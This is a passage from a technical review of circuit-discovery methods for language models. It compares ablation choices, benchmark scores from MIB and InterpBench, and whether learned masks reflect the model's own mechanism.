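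Yu and colleagues also removed each circuit's heads from the model one layer at a time. In most layers, removing DiscoGP's heads lowered accuracy more, especially early in the model. But DiscoGP keeps more heads in those layers, so this test also removed more heads. A better test would be to train the same masks with interchange ablation and see which components remain. Yu and colleagues did train an IOI circuit with mean ablation, but they reported only its size and scores.

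They take the factual-recall circuits as support for a two-stage account in which early MLPs retrieve a fact and later heads pass it on. In these circuits, MLPs keep more weights than attention heads, especially in the early layers, and most of the late-layer edges between MLPs and heads run from MLPs to heads. This pattern fits the account, but the design of GPT-2 Small also favours the pattern. Each layer has twice as many MLP weights as attention weights. In the last layer, 396 possible edges lead from earlier MLPs into attention heads and only 144 lead from heads into the MLP, so even a random selection would contain more of the first kind.

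### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson agree with Yu and colleagues that interchange removes information only partly, because a corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the original. They want a replacement that contains nothing about the prompt but also does as little harm as possible. Their solution, optimal ablation, is to replace component A with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D( M(x) ‖ M(x) with A set to a )

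where M(x) is the full model's output and D is the KL divergence. They start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average divergence than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Taking the activation from a random prompt is the same as drawing a constant at random, and the average divergence over those draws can't be lower than that of the best constant. In practice, gradient descent may not find the exact minimum.

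The table shows the results for single components on IOI. The last column gives the median ratio, over components, of the divergence under optimal ablation to the divergence under each of the other methods. "Random prompt" means another ordinary IOI prompt, while interchange uses a matching prompt with different names.

| Ablation | Average KL divergence | Optimal ablation's divergence as a share |
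|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Interchange | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

On this evidence, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from the zero value itself rather than from the lost information. Optimal ablation and interchange give nearly the same result for the typical component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so a few components must account for most of that difference.

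To find circuits, Li and Janson trained one constant for each node together with a mask over the edges. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. At each step, the edge's mask takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise 0 or 1. Only the values in between contribute to the gradient. Such values occur in a quarter of the draws when θ is 0.5 but in about 1% when θ is 0.99, so training concentrates on edges whose membership is still uncertain. ACDC and EAP can't use optimal ablation in this way, because the best constants change with the circuit and would need retraining for every candidate circuit.

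At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than under interchange ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than with activations from random prompts. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest divergence of the four methods on Greater-Than. Li and Janson did not test zero ablation on whole circuits.

Optimal ablation also makes the hand-made circuits look much better. Under the other three ablations, the search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made IOI circuit and had 84% to 85% lower divergence. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower divergence. The corresponding figures for Greater-Than are 70% to 84% and 42%. Li and Janson argue that people who studied the model closely probably found most of the important components, so if their circuits score poorly on a test, the test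 is probably measuring spoofing.

That argument assumes that the hand-made circuits are good, which a faithfulness test is partly meant to check. The constants may also account for part of a low divergence. GPT-2 Small can have up to 19,200 of these trained constants (64 for each head and 768 for each MLP and the embedding). They are the same for every prompt, so they can't indicate which name is right, but they can make the model more likely to produce a name. Optimal ablation therefore helps the circuit with what the prompts have in common even more than mean ablation does. It suits a researcher who wants to know which components carry information that varies between prompts. A circuit with fixed constants can also run without a second prompt, which meets part of Yu and colleagues' demand.

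*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a simpler version. It trains a vector for each component separately, before the search begins, and then substitutes these vectors as if they came from a corrupted prompt. This lets search methods that can't retrain the vectors use them, but the vectors are no longer the best ones for the final circuit. The training also minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task instead of the divergence from the full model, so a vector can improve the model's answers as well as preserve them.

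### Which comparisons are like for like

A comparison between two methods is fair if both used the same ablation in the search and in the test, with the same prompts and measure. DiscoGP's comparison with weight pruning is fair because both methods used zero ablation in training and testing. Its comparison with ACDC and EAP is not, because those methods chose their edges by substituting other activations. DiscoGP and Edge Pruning also can't be ranked from their published IOI scores, because DiscoGP's is 100% accuracy under zero ablation and Edge Pruning's is a KL divergence of about 0.2 under interchange ablation.

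Chen and colleagues' later test is fairer because ACDC also searched with zeros, and ACDC still did worse than edge-only DiscoGP. ACDC also did worse than learned masks when researchers used its usual interchange ablation throughout, as in the comparison with Edge Pruning on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Li and Janson found the same with a different mask-learning method. Their 385-edge IOI circuit had a divergence of 0.220, 48% lower than the best ACDC circuit of similar size, and ACDC needed about twice as many edges to match it. The switch to zeros therefore explains only part of ACDC's poor results in the DiscoGP study.

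## Benchmark comparisons at equal circuit size

Even with the same ablation, prompts and measure, which method performs better can depend on the size of the circuits. Suppose that with 1% of the edges, method A recovers 60% of the model's logit difference and method B recovers 20%, but with 10% of the edges, A recovers 70% and B recovers 95%. Published circuits rarely have the same size, because settings such as ACDC's threshold don't fix the number of edges in advance.

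### Turning a curve into a score

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with every edge ablated, and m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully ablated one and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

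Plotting f against k, the share of edges kept, gives a curve, and the benchmark's two scores are areas on that graph:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from the model in either direction, so lower is better. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A CPR above 1 counts as better still, although it means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

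CPR and CMD also measure different circuits. To calculate CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP-IG can therefore have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model.

Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the horizontal axis, while sizes from 50% to 100% cover half of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015, which is better than most methods achieve on IOI. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges, and many published IOI circuits are not much larger. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits.

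To compare circuits made of edges with circuits made of nodes, the benchmark counts a node as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only part of a node's output vector, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge. A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges, so including it whole would exceed the 1% limit. Mueller and colleagues therefore score nodes one output dimension at a time, and each of the head's 768 dimensions counts as about half an edge.

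### Uniform gradient sampling

The benchmark's only mask-learning method is Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns each edge's probability θ of belonging to the circuit:

1. Give each edge a trainable number and put it through a sigmoid to get θ.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw a mask value for every edge. With probability w = θ(1 − θ), the value is a random number between 0 and 1. With probability θ − w/2 it is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
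3. Run the model with these masks on its edges, as in Edge Pruning.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the full model and its slope with respect to each mask value. For each edge, average the slopes over the prompts where its mask fell strictly between 0 and 1.
5. Add the slope of a sparsity penalty, adjust the trainable numbers and repeat.

If θ is 0.9, the mask is 1 in 85.5% of draws, 0 in 5.5%, and between 0 and 1 in the other 9%. Its average is also 0.9.

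Step 2 draws its random numbers uniformly because, with the other masks held fixed, the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the loss with the edge fully on minus the loss with it fully off. Averaging enough draws therefore measures the effect of removing the whole edge, even if the loss is flat near both ends. EAP-IG also averages slopes along a path, but with every edge in place, whereas UGS measures each edge while others are partly or wholly removed, as they will be in the finished circuit.

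Li and Janson found that, at every circuit size, UGS gave a lower divergence than ACDC, EAP and edge masks drawn from the hard concrete distribution, which Edge Pruning also uses. This held on IOI and Greater-Than under all four ablations they tried.

Mueller and colleagues instead ran UGS with one penalty, chosen on validation prompts, and ranked the edges by θ to build circuits of every size. This may understate how well UGS can perform, because a single penalty trains the masks for roughly one circuit size.

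### Scores for patching, attribution and masks

The benchmark has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The colour questions include the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues used eleven model-task pairs in which the model can do the task.

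They could run every method on only three of the eleven. CMD comes first in each cell and CPR second.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
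| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |

The scores for random edges are a useful check on the measure. If circuits with up to half the edges recover nothing, and the benchmark interpolates linearly from there to the full model, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75, the same values as in the first column.

Edge patching here measures the effect of each edge once, in the intact model, unlike ACDC, which takes earlier removals into account. Edge patching was best on GPT-2 Small but much worse than EAP on Qwen by CMD, even though EAP only approximates the same measurement. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer prompts for edge patching because it is slow, and effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. The second reason can't explain why EAP did better,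 because EAP also scores edges separately.

UGS matched the attribution methods on IOI but had a worse CMD on multiple choice. Its CPR on IOI was low, but a value just below 1 is expected from masks trained to reproduce the model's output.

On the two larger models, the comparison is mostly between versions of attribution patching. Edge patching would have taken too long, as would searches with optimal ablation, and Mueller and colleagues excluded anything that needed more than a week. UGS did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU even with one prompt at a time. The CMD scores of the remaining edge methods were:

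| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

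The main finding in *MIB* is that EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average over the whole benchmark. But its advantage over ordinary EAP, measured by CMD, comes largely from IOI on Qwen. On Llama, EAP is about as good, and slightly better on multiple choice and the harder science questions.

Small differences in these tables may not hold on other prompts. On the benchmark's private test set, EAP's CMD for Llama on ARC Easy was 0.20 instead of 0.11, twice EAP-IG's 0.10. On ARC Challenge, EAP-IG's CPR dropped from 0.98 to 0.31, barely above the score for random edges, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. Such a large change in only one score suggests either an error in the tables or an unstable measure.

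All the tests use interchange ablation, which favours searches that also use it. When EAP used mean ablation or optimal-ablation vectors in its search, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small was about 0.3 instead of 0.03. Scoring node outputs by attribution also did badly on most tasks, partly because each node counts as so many edges.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits.

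Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in their entries. One entry averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks, much as Gu and colleagues did with EAP. A hybrid entry averaged all four sets of scores.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but chose edges differently. They recalculated the scores on resampled training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help produce the right answer, and replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

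The table again lists CMD first and CPR second.

| Entry | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Average of three attribution methods | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid of all four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
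| Revised edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

Path scoring did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD in Qwen was 0.57, not much better than the score for random edges.

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable and conclude that combining methods is promising. However, the gains are mostly in CPR, and on IOI the baseline's CPR was already 1.85, well above 1. Raising it to 2.43 gives circuits that exaggerate the model's preference even more. CMD improves by only 0.01 on IOI. For multiple choice on Llama, revised edge selection had a worse CMD than plain EAP, at 0.45 compared with 0.09.

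The comparison with the baselines has another weakness. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but the baseline scores match the public-test scores in *MIB*. They also had no running-time measurements, and most entries covered only the smaller models.

### Models trained to contain a known circuit

Neither competition score measures whether a method found the edges the model uses. The compiled tracr models allow that check, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides small transformers trained to carry out a known program with particular components.

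Gupta and colleagues build on interchange intervention training. They assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer. They then run both on one input, replace a step's value and the matching component's activation with those from a second input, and train the transformer to give the program's new output. With this training alone, components outside the circuit can still influence the output, so the researchers add a strictness loss, which patches those components and penalises any change in the output. Another loss keeps the output correct when nothing is patched.

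The main comparison of search methods uses 16 of the collection's 86 models. Gupta and colleagues measured each method's AUC for separating circuit edges from the rest, then compared the methods across models. The effect size in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen AUC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen AUC from the other method, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to have the higher AUC.

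| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing, node masks | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edge masks | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly did better than ordinary EAP and than masks over nodes. Gupta and colleagues also call it substantially better than masks over edges, but the effect size of 0.541 is below 0.56, their minimum for a small effect. They name an unpaired test, but with 16 scores per method, such a test could not give a p-value of 0.028 for an effect that small. The p-values probably come from a paired test, in which a small but consistent lead can be significant. With ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.028 is also weak evidence.

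Edge masks did almost as well as ACDC, so the poor result for Subnetwork Probing is due more to masking whole nodes than to learning masks. Miller and colleagues' results on the compiled models had suggested the same.

EAP's low score may be partly due to how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models and suspect that training them to perfect accuracy was the cause. Small gradients are a particular problem for EAP.

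The known circuits are also open to doubt. Patching any one component outside the circuit with an activation from another input (interchange ablation) almost never changes the answer. But when Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all of these components at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on classification tasks and was 53% and 0% on the two tasks with numerical answers. The 0% partly reflects a strict tolerance, since nearly all the answers were within 0.5 of the original. Zeroing single components outside the circuit also changed the output in several models. The labels are therefore most reliable for interchange ablation, and would be a doubtful standard for a method such as DiscoGP that uses zero ablation.

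### Agreement with the methods' own papers

Hanna and colleagues' claim that integrated gradients improve on EAP has the most support. It holds on the models with known circuits and on average in *MIB*, though not on every Llama task. Syed and colleagues' claim that attribution patching outperforms ACDC does not hold on the models with known circuits, where ACDC nearly always had the higher AUC. Syed and colleagues tested naturally trained models and used hand-made circuits as the reference, so both results could be correct.

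Researchers still disagree about whether ACDC is better than EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between them, but with only 16 models, this result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC's circuits were far more accurate than EAP-IG's at the same size. *MIB* doesn't include ACDC, so it can't settle the question.

The benchmark does not support Li and Janson's claim that UGS leads at every circuit size, since UGS at best matches EAP-IG on IOI. But Li and Janson compared UGS with ordinary EAP, used KL divergence, and focused on small circuits, which have little influence on CMD.

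The benchmarks include no result for Edge Pruning by itself. It appears only in the shared task, where it was initialized from EAP-IG scores and its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's. Bhaskar and colleagues claimed an advantage for circuits with at most a few per cent of the edges, but CMD is least informative at those sizes. Edge-level Subnetwork Probing is the most similar method with a result on known circuits.

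Neither *MIB* nor *InterpBench* includes DiscoGP or weight pruning, and neither could include weight pruning without a new measure of size. *MIB* measures circuit size by counting edges, and a weight mask usually leaves every edge in place, so the resulting circuit would usually have a size of 100%. The known circuits in *InterpBench* specify which components and edges belong to the circuit, but not which weights.

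## Whether a learned mask reveals the model's own mechanism

A circuit can do well on every benchmark and still work differently from the model it came from. Learned masks are especially open to this objection, which runs as follows:

1. A mask consists of trained parameters. Gradient descent adjusts them until the masked model gives the desired output.
2. Training a mask can produce a subnetwork that does a task even if the full network can't do the task, or does it in another way.
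3. A subnetwork's accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that the full model works the same way.

The objection depends on whether training can find a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, and a small example shows how it could. Suppose three components affect the right name's lead over the wrong one. A and B each add s to the lead, and C reads B's output and subtracts it. The full model's lead is s + s − s = s. Without B, C has nothing to subtract and the lead is still s, but without A the lead is 0. The model's answer therefore depends on A. Yet a circuit that contains only the path from the input through B to the output also has a lead of s on every prompt. This circuit is as small and as faithful as the path through A, so the training objective doesn't favor A's path.

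The example is hypothetical, although GPT-2 Small does contain heads that lower the right name's logit. This case differs from memorisation, in which a mask keeps whatever happens to give the right answers on the training prompts. Testing on new prompts reveals memorisation because accuracy falls, as it did for DiscoGP on factual recall, but it can't reveal a problem with the circuit through B, whose output still matches the model's. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on held-out prompts, but they concede that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation in the full model.

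### Masks over random and shuffled weights

The idea that a mask can create abilities is older than automated circuit discovery. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) that untrained networks contain subnetworks that recognise images well. Their algorithm chose which random weights to keep without changing their values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, subnetworks found this way in wide, deep networks performed as well as a full network with trained weights.

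Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found the same for translation. They built every layer from a single random weight matrix by giving each layer its own mask. The resulting model scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, on one benchmark. With trained word embeddings, which they also left unchanged, it scored 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

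Wei and colleagues' study of DiscoGP, a circuit-discovery method, provides similar evidence from random speech networks. Together, these experiments firmly support the second premise for masks over weights. They don't show that learning a mask over a trained model will produce a new mechanism instead of finding the existing one, which may be much easier.

Conmy and colleagues ran a related test on the methods they compared with ACDC. They made "reset networks" by shuffling the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices, along with each MLP's biases. Shuffling destroys the model's abilities but preserves simple statistics, such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They then searched the reset network for a circuit whose output matched that of the trained model. If a method finds one, it has found a circuit for a behaviour that the reset network doesn't have.

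On the induction task, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and head importance scores all reached a much lower KL divergence in the trained network than in the reset one, so all three respond to something the model learned. But Subnetwork Probing and head importance scores could also reduce the divergence in the reset network with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing could do so to some extent with interchange ablation. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

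This is weaker evidence against trained masks than it appears, because head importance scores involve no mask training. The result may arise because zeroing scrambled components removes noise and so brings the output closer to the trained model's without restoring induction. When Conmy and colleagues plotted each task's own metric, the reset networks' scores changed little with the number of edges, which also suggests that the methods weren't assembling working circuits.

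The test was also small. The induction model has 16 heads, so even with separate masks for queries, keys and values, Subnetwork Probing adjusted only about 48 attention masks. DiscoGP adjusts tens of millions of masks in GPT-2 Small.

### How much freedom a mask has

One can measure this difference by counting the possible masks. If a mask keeps k of n parts, there are C(n, k) ways to choose them, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits needed to specify one choice. When n is large and p is the share kept, this is approximately

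n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The bit counts in the table are calculations from published circuit sizes, not results reported in any of the papers.

| What the circuit selects on IOI | Parts in GPT-2 Small | Share kept | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, hand-made circuit | 144 | 26 heads | About 95 |
| Edges, DiscoGP | About 32,000 | 2.03% | About 4,600 |
| Weights, DiscoGP | About 85 million | 1.79% | About 11 million |

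The weight mask has roughly 2,400 times as many bits as the edge mask. A mask can fit at most as many arbitrary yes-or-no answers as it has bits. For 200 IOI prompts with two possible names each, memorising the answers takes at most 200 bits, so even the edge mask has far more than it needs. Researchers therefore can't rule out memorisation without testing new prompts, but the limit is too loose to show that a mask has memorised anything, because many masks give the same answers and most give nonsense.

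Mask learning, ACDC and EAP all choose from the same set of possible circuits when they return the same number of edges, so the size of that set doesn't distinguish masks from patching either. The methods differ in how thoroughly they search for a combination of edges that works. Mask learning tunes the whole combination to match the model's output, so it is more likely than ACDC or EAP to find an unusual one, if one exists.

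### Several circuits for one task

If many different circuits reproduce a model's output equally well, a faithful circuit is less likely to be the one the model uses. In GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning runs with different random seeds give about equally faithful circuits that usually share only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. At 60% overlap, two circuits of equal size each lack a quarter of the other's edges.

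This overlap is still far more than chance, since two random circuits with 2.5% of the edges would share about 1.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant. If so, each circuit might contain a different selection of the routes the model uses. But the same overlap could arise if some edges belonged to routes that have no effect in the full model, as with B, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing circuits.

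In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainty of a search by testing every circuit in a very small network. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

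They repeated the experiment with other gates and hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. Sparsity did not single out one explanation either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they examined only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

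These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit has little to reproduce, and the test required correct answers rather than the same output distribution. The totals also appear to include circuits that differ only by a harmless extra edge. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its components for far more tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would have to show that the problem disappears in larger models.

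*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 separately trained recurrent networks instead of circuits within one network. All 30 learned to report with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in at least 90% of interventions had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A full model and a circuit taken from it are also two networks with similar behaviour, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they work the same way.

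However, circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues. For example, two circuits might include different heads that copy the same name to the output. Having several possible circuits matters most when they would lead a researcher to different conclusions about the model.

### Three statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test uses a task score, such as the logit difference on IOI, and assumes that the circuit meets the requirement. The circuit fails if the data contradict that assumption at the 5% level.

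**Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the assumption is

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1

The test requires a circuit to score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower, so a circuit that scores higher on 70% of prompts fails. The test does not account for the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 3 higher on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest passes.

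Under the independence criterion, the scores of the model that remains after the circuit is removed (the complement) should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. This is stricter than requiring the complement's accuracy to fall to chance. A complement that is right half the time fails if it tends to score higher on the prompts where the full model scores higher, because it still contains relevant information.

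Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than an irrelevant one. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the average change in score. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 times for the other tasks. Removing an edge from the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do. The significance threshold is stricter for circuits with more edges because they require more tests.

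They tested two circuits from compiled programs and four that researchers had found by hand in trained models:

| Test | Compiled programs | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both pass | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independence | Both pass | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimality | Both pass | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Neither the IOI circuit nor the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Small passed any of the tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

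A pass means only that the test produced no clear evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would pass a bad circuit, and a test with too few prompts could miss a real difference. The results show that the hand-made circuits are an unreliable standard for judging masks. But none of the six circuits came from a learned mask, so the results don't show whether circuits from Edge Pruning or DiscoGP would do better.

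Comparing a learned mask with random circuits would also be too weak a test. Training selects the mask for faithfulness, so it should beat a random choice of edges even if it isolates a mechanism that the model doesn't use. A mask trained on a reset network would be a better comparison, because it would be fitted to the task in the same way.

### Which explanations each check can exclude

A learned mask reveals the model's own mechanism only if the model relies on the path that the mask keeps. Defenders of learned masks can point out that the model's weights are frozen and the mask can only remove parts of the model, so whatever the circuit does was already possible with those weights. But this is also true of random networks, and B's path exists in the full model whether or not the model relies on it.

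Testing the complement can detect the simplest case, where the circuit contains only B's path, because the complement still contains A and answers correctly. DiscoGP's completeness loss would therefore discourage that circuit. But, as with redundant edges, a circuit without A can still pass if it includes an earlier component that A depends on. Low complement accuracy also partly reflects successful training, since the completeness loss trains the mask to make the complement fail.

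Removing parts of a model can hurt its accuracy on a task even if those parts are not specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks from one task to another. Removing this shared set hurts accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, but a circuit that would appear for almost any task explains little about how the model does a particular one.

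The damage from removing a circuit also depends on the type of ablation. With interchange ablation, Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and they conclude that removal tests alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

Recovering a known circuit is better evidence, because the researcher can check the mask against the edges the model uses. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled programs, so it does not generally select invented mechanisms over real ones. But compiled models have few spare components that could form an alternative mechanism. The trained models in *InterpBench* are a harder test, and edge masks did almost as well as ACDC on them. Neither test covers masks over weights, which have the most freedom to construct an alternative.

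A more direct check is to cut the same edge in both the circuit and the full model. In the example, cutting the edge into B destroys the circuit but leaves the full model's output unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues ran this check on four Edge Pruning circuits and found no mismatch that large, which is good evidence that those circuits don't depend heavily on a path like B's. A mismatch would not prove that the path was an artifact of the mask, because an edge with no effect in the full model may be a genuine backup. Bhaskar and colleagues advise researchers to confirm anything they learn from a circuit in the full model, whichever method they used.

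Comparing a circuit with one found in a random or reset network can show that the circuit uses something the model learned. However, the circuit could still be using a learned path that has no net effect in the full model.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. The circuit through B is as good as the one through A for extracting a small network that performs IOI, but it is useless for stopping the full model from performing IOI, because removing B changes nothing.

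## Whether the same circuit is found on new prompts and samples

A circuit that works on one set of prompts may fail on others. Researchers can test this by keeping the sentence template and changing only the details, such as replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob. They can also change the wording, for instance from active to passive, while keeping the task the same. A circuit that passes only the first test might be specific to one kind of sentence, so the usual claim that it is the model's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) requires both tests.

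Researchers can run the original circuit on the new prompts, or search again and compare the two circuits. The results can differ because several circuits may fit the same data equally well.

### Measuring overlap

Most studies compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one search returns edges a, b, c, d and e, and another returns c, d, e, f and g. They share three of the seven distinct edges, so the Jaccard index J is 0.43, although each circuit contains 60% of the other. If the second search returns only c, d and e, J is 3/5, or 0.6, even though the first circuit contains all of the second. J can therefore be low because the circuits differ in size.

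The index also depends on how much of the model each circuit keeps. Two random selections that each keep a share p of the edges have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.026 when p is 5% and 0.54 when p is 70%. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore far above chance for circuits that keep 5% of the edges, but barely above chance for circuits that keep 70%.

### New samples from the same templates

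Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report the highest overlaps in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several search methods in one framework, and used it to run EAP-IG, the attribution method with integrated gradients, on three random samples of prompts for IOI and Greater-Than. Across six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, the average overlap between samples was 0.80 to 0.92.

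These circuits consist of nodes, not edges, and they are large. Seth and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the same setting keeps 70% of nodes, so random circuits of that size would overlap at about 0.54. The measured overlaps are clearly higher, but they are weak evidence of whether a search would find the same small circuit twice.

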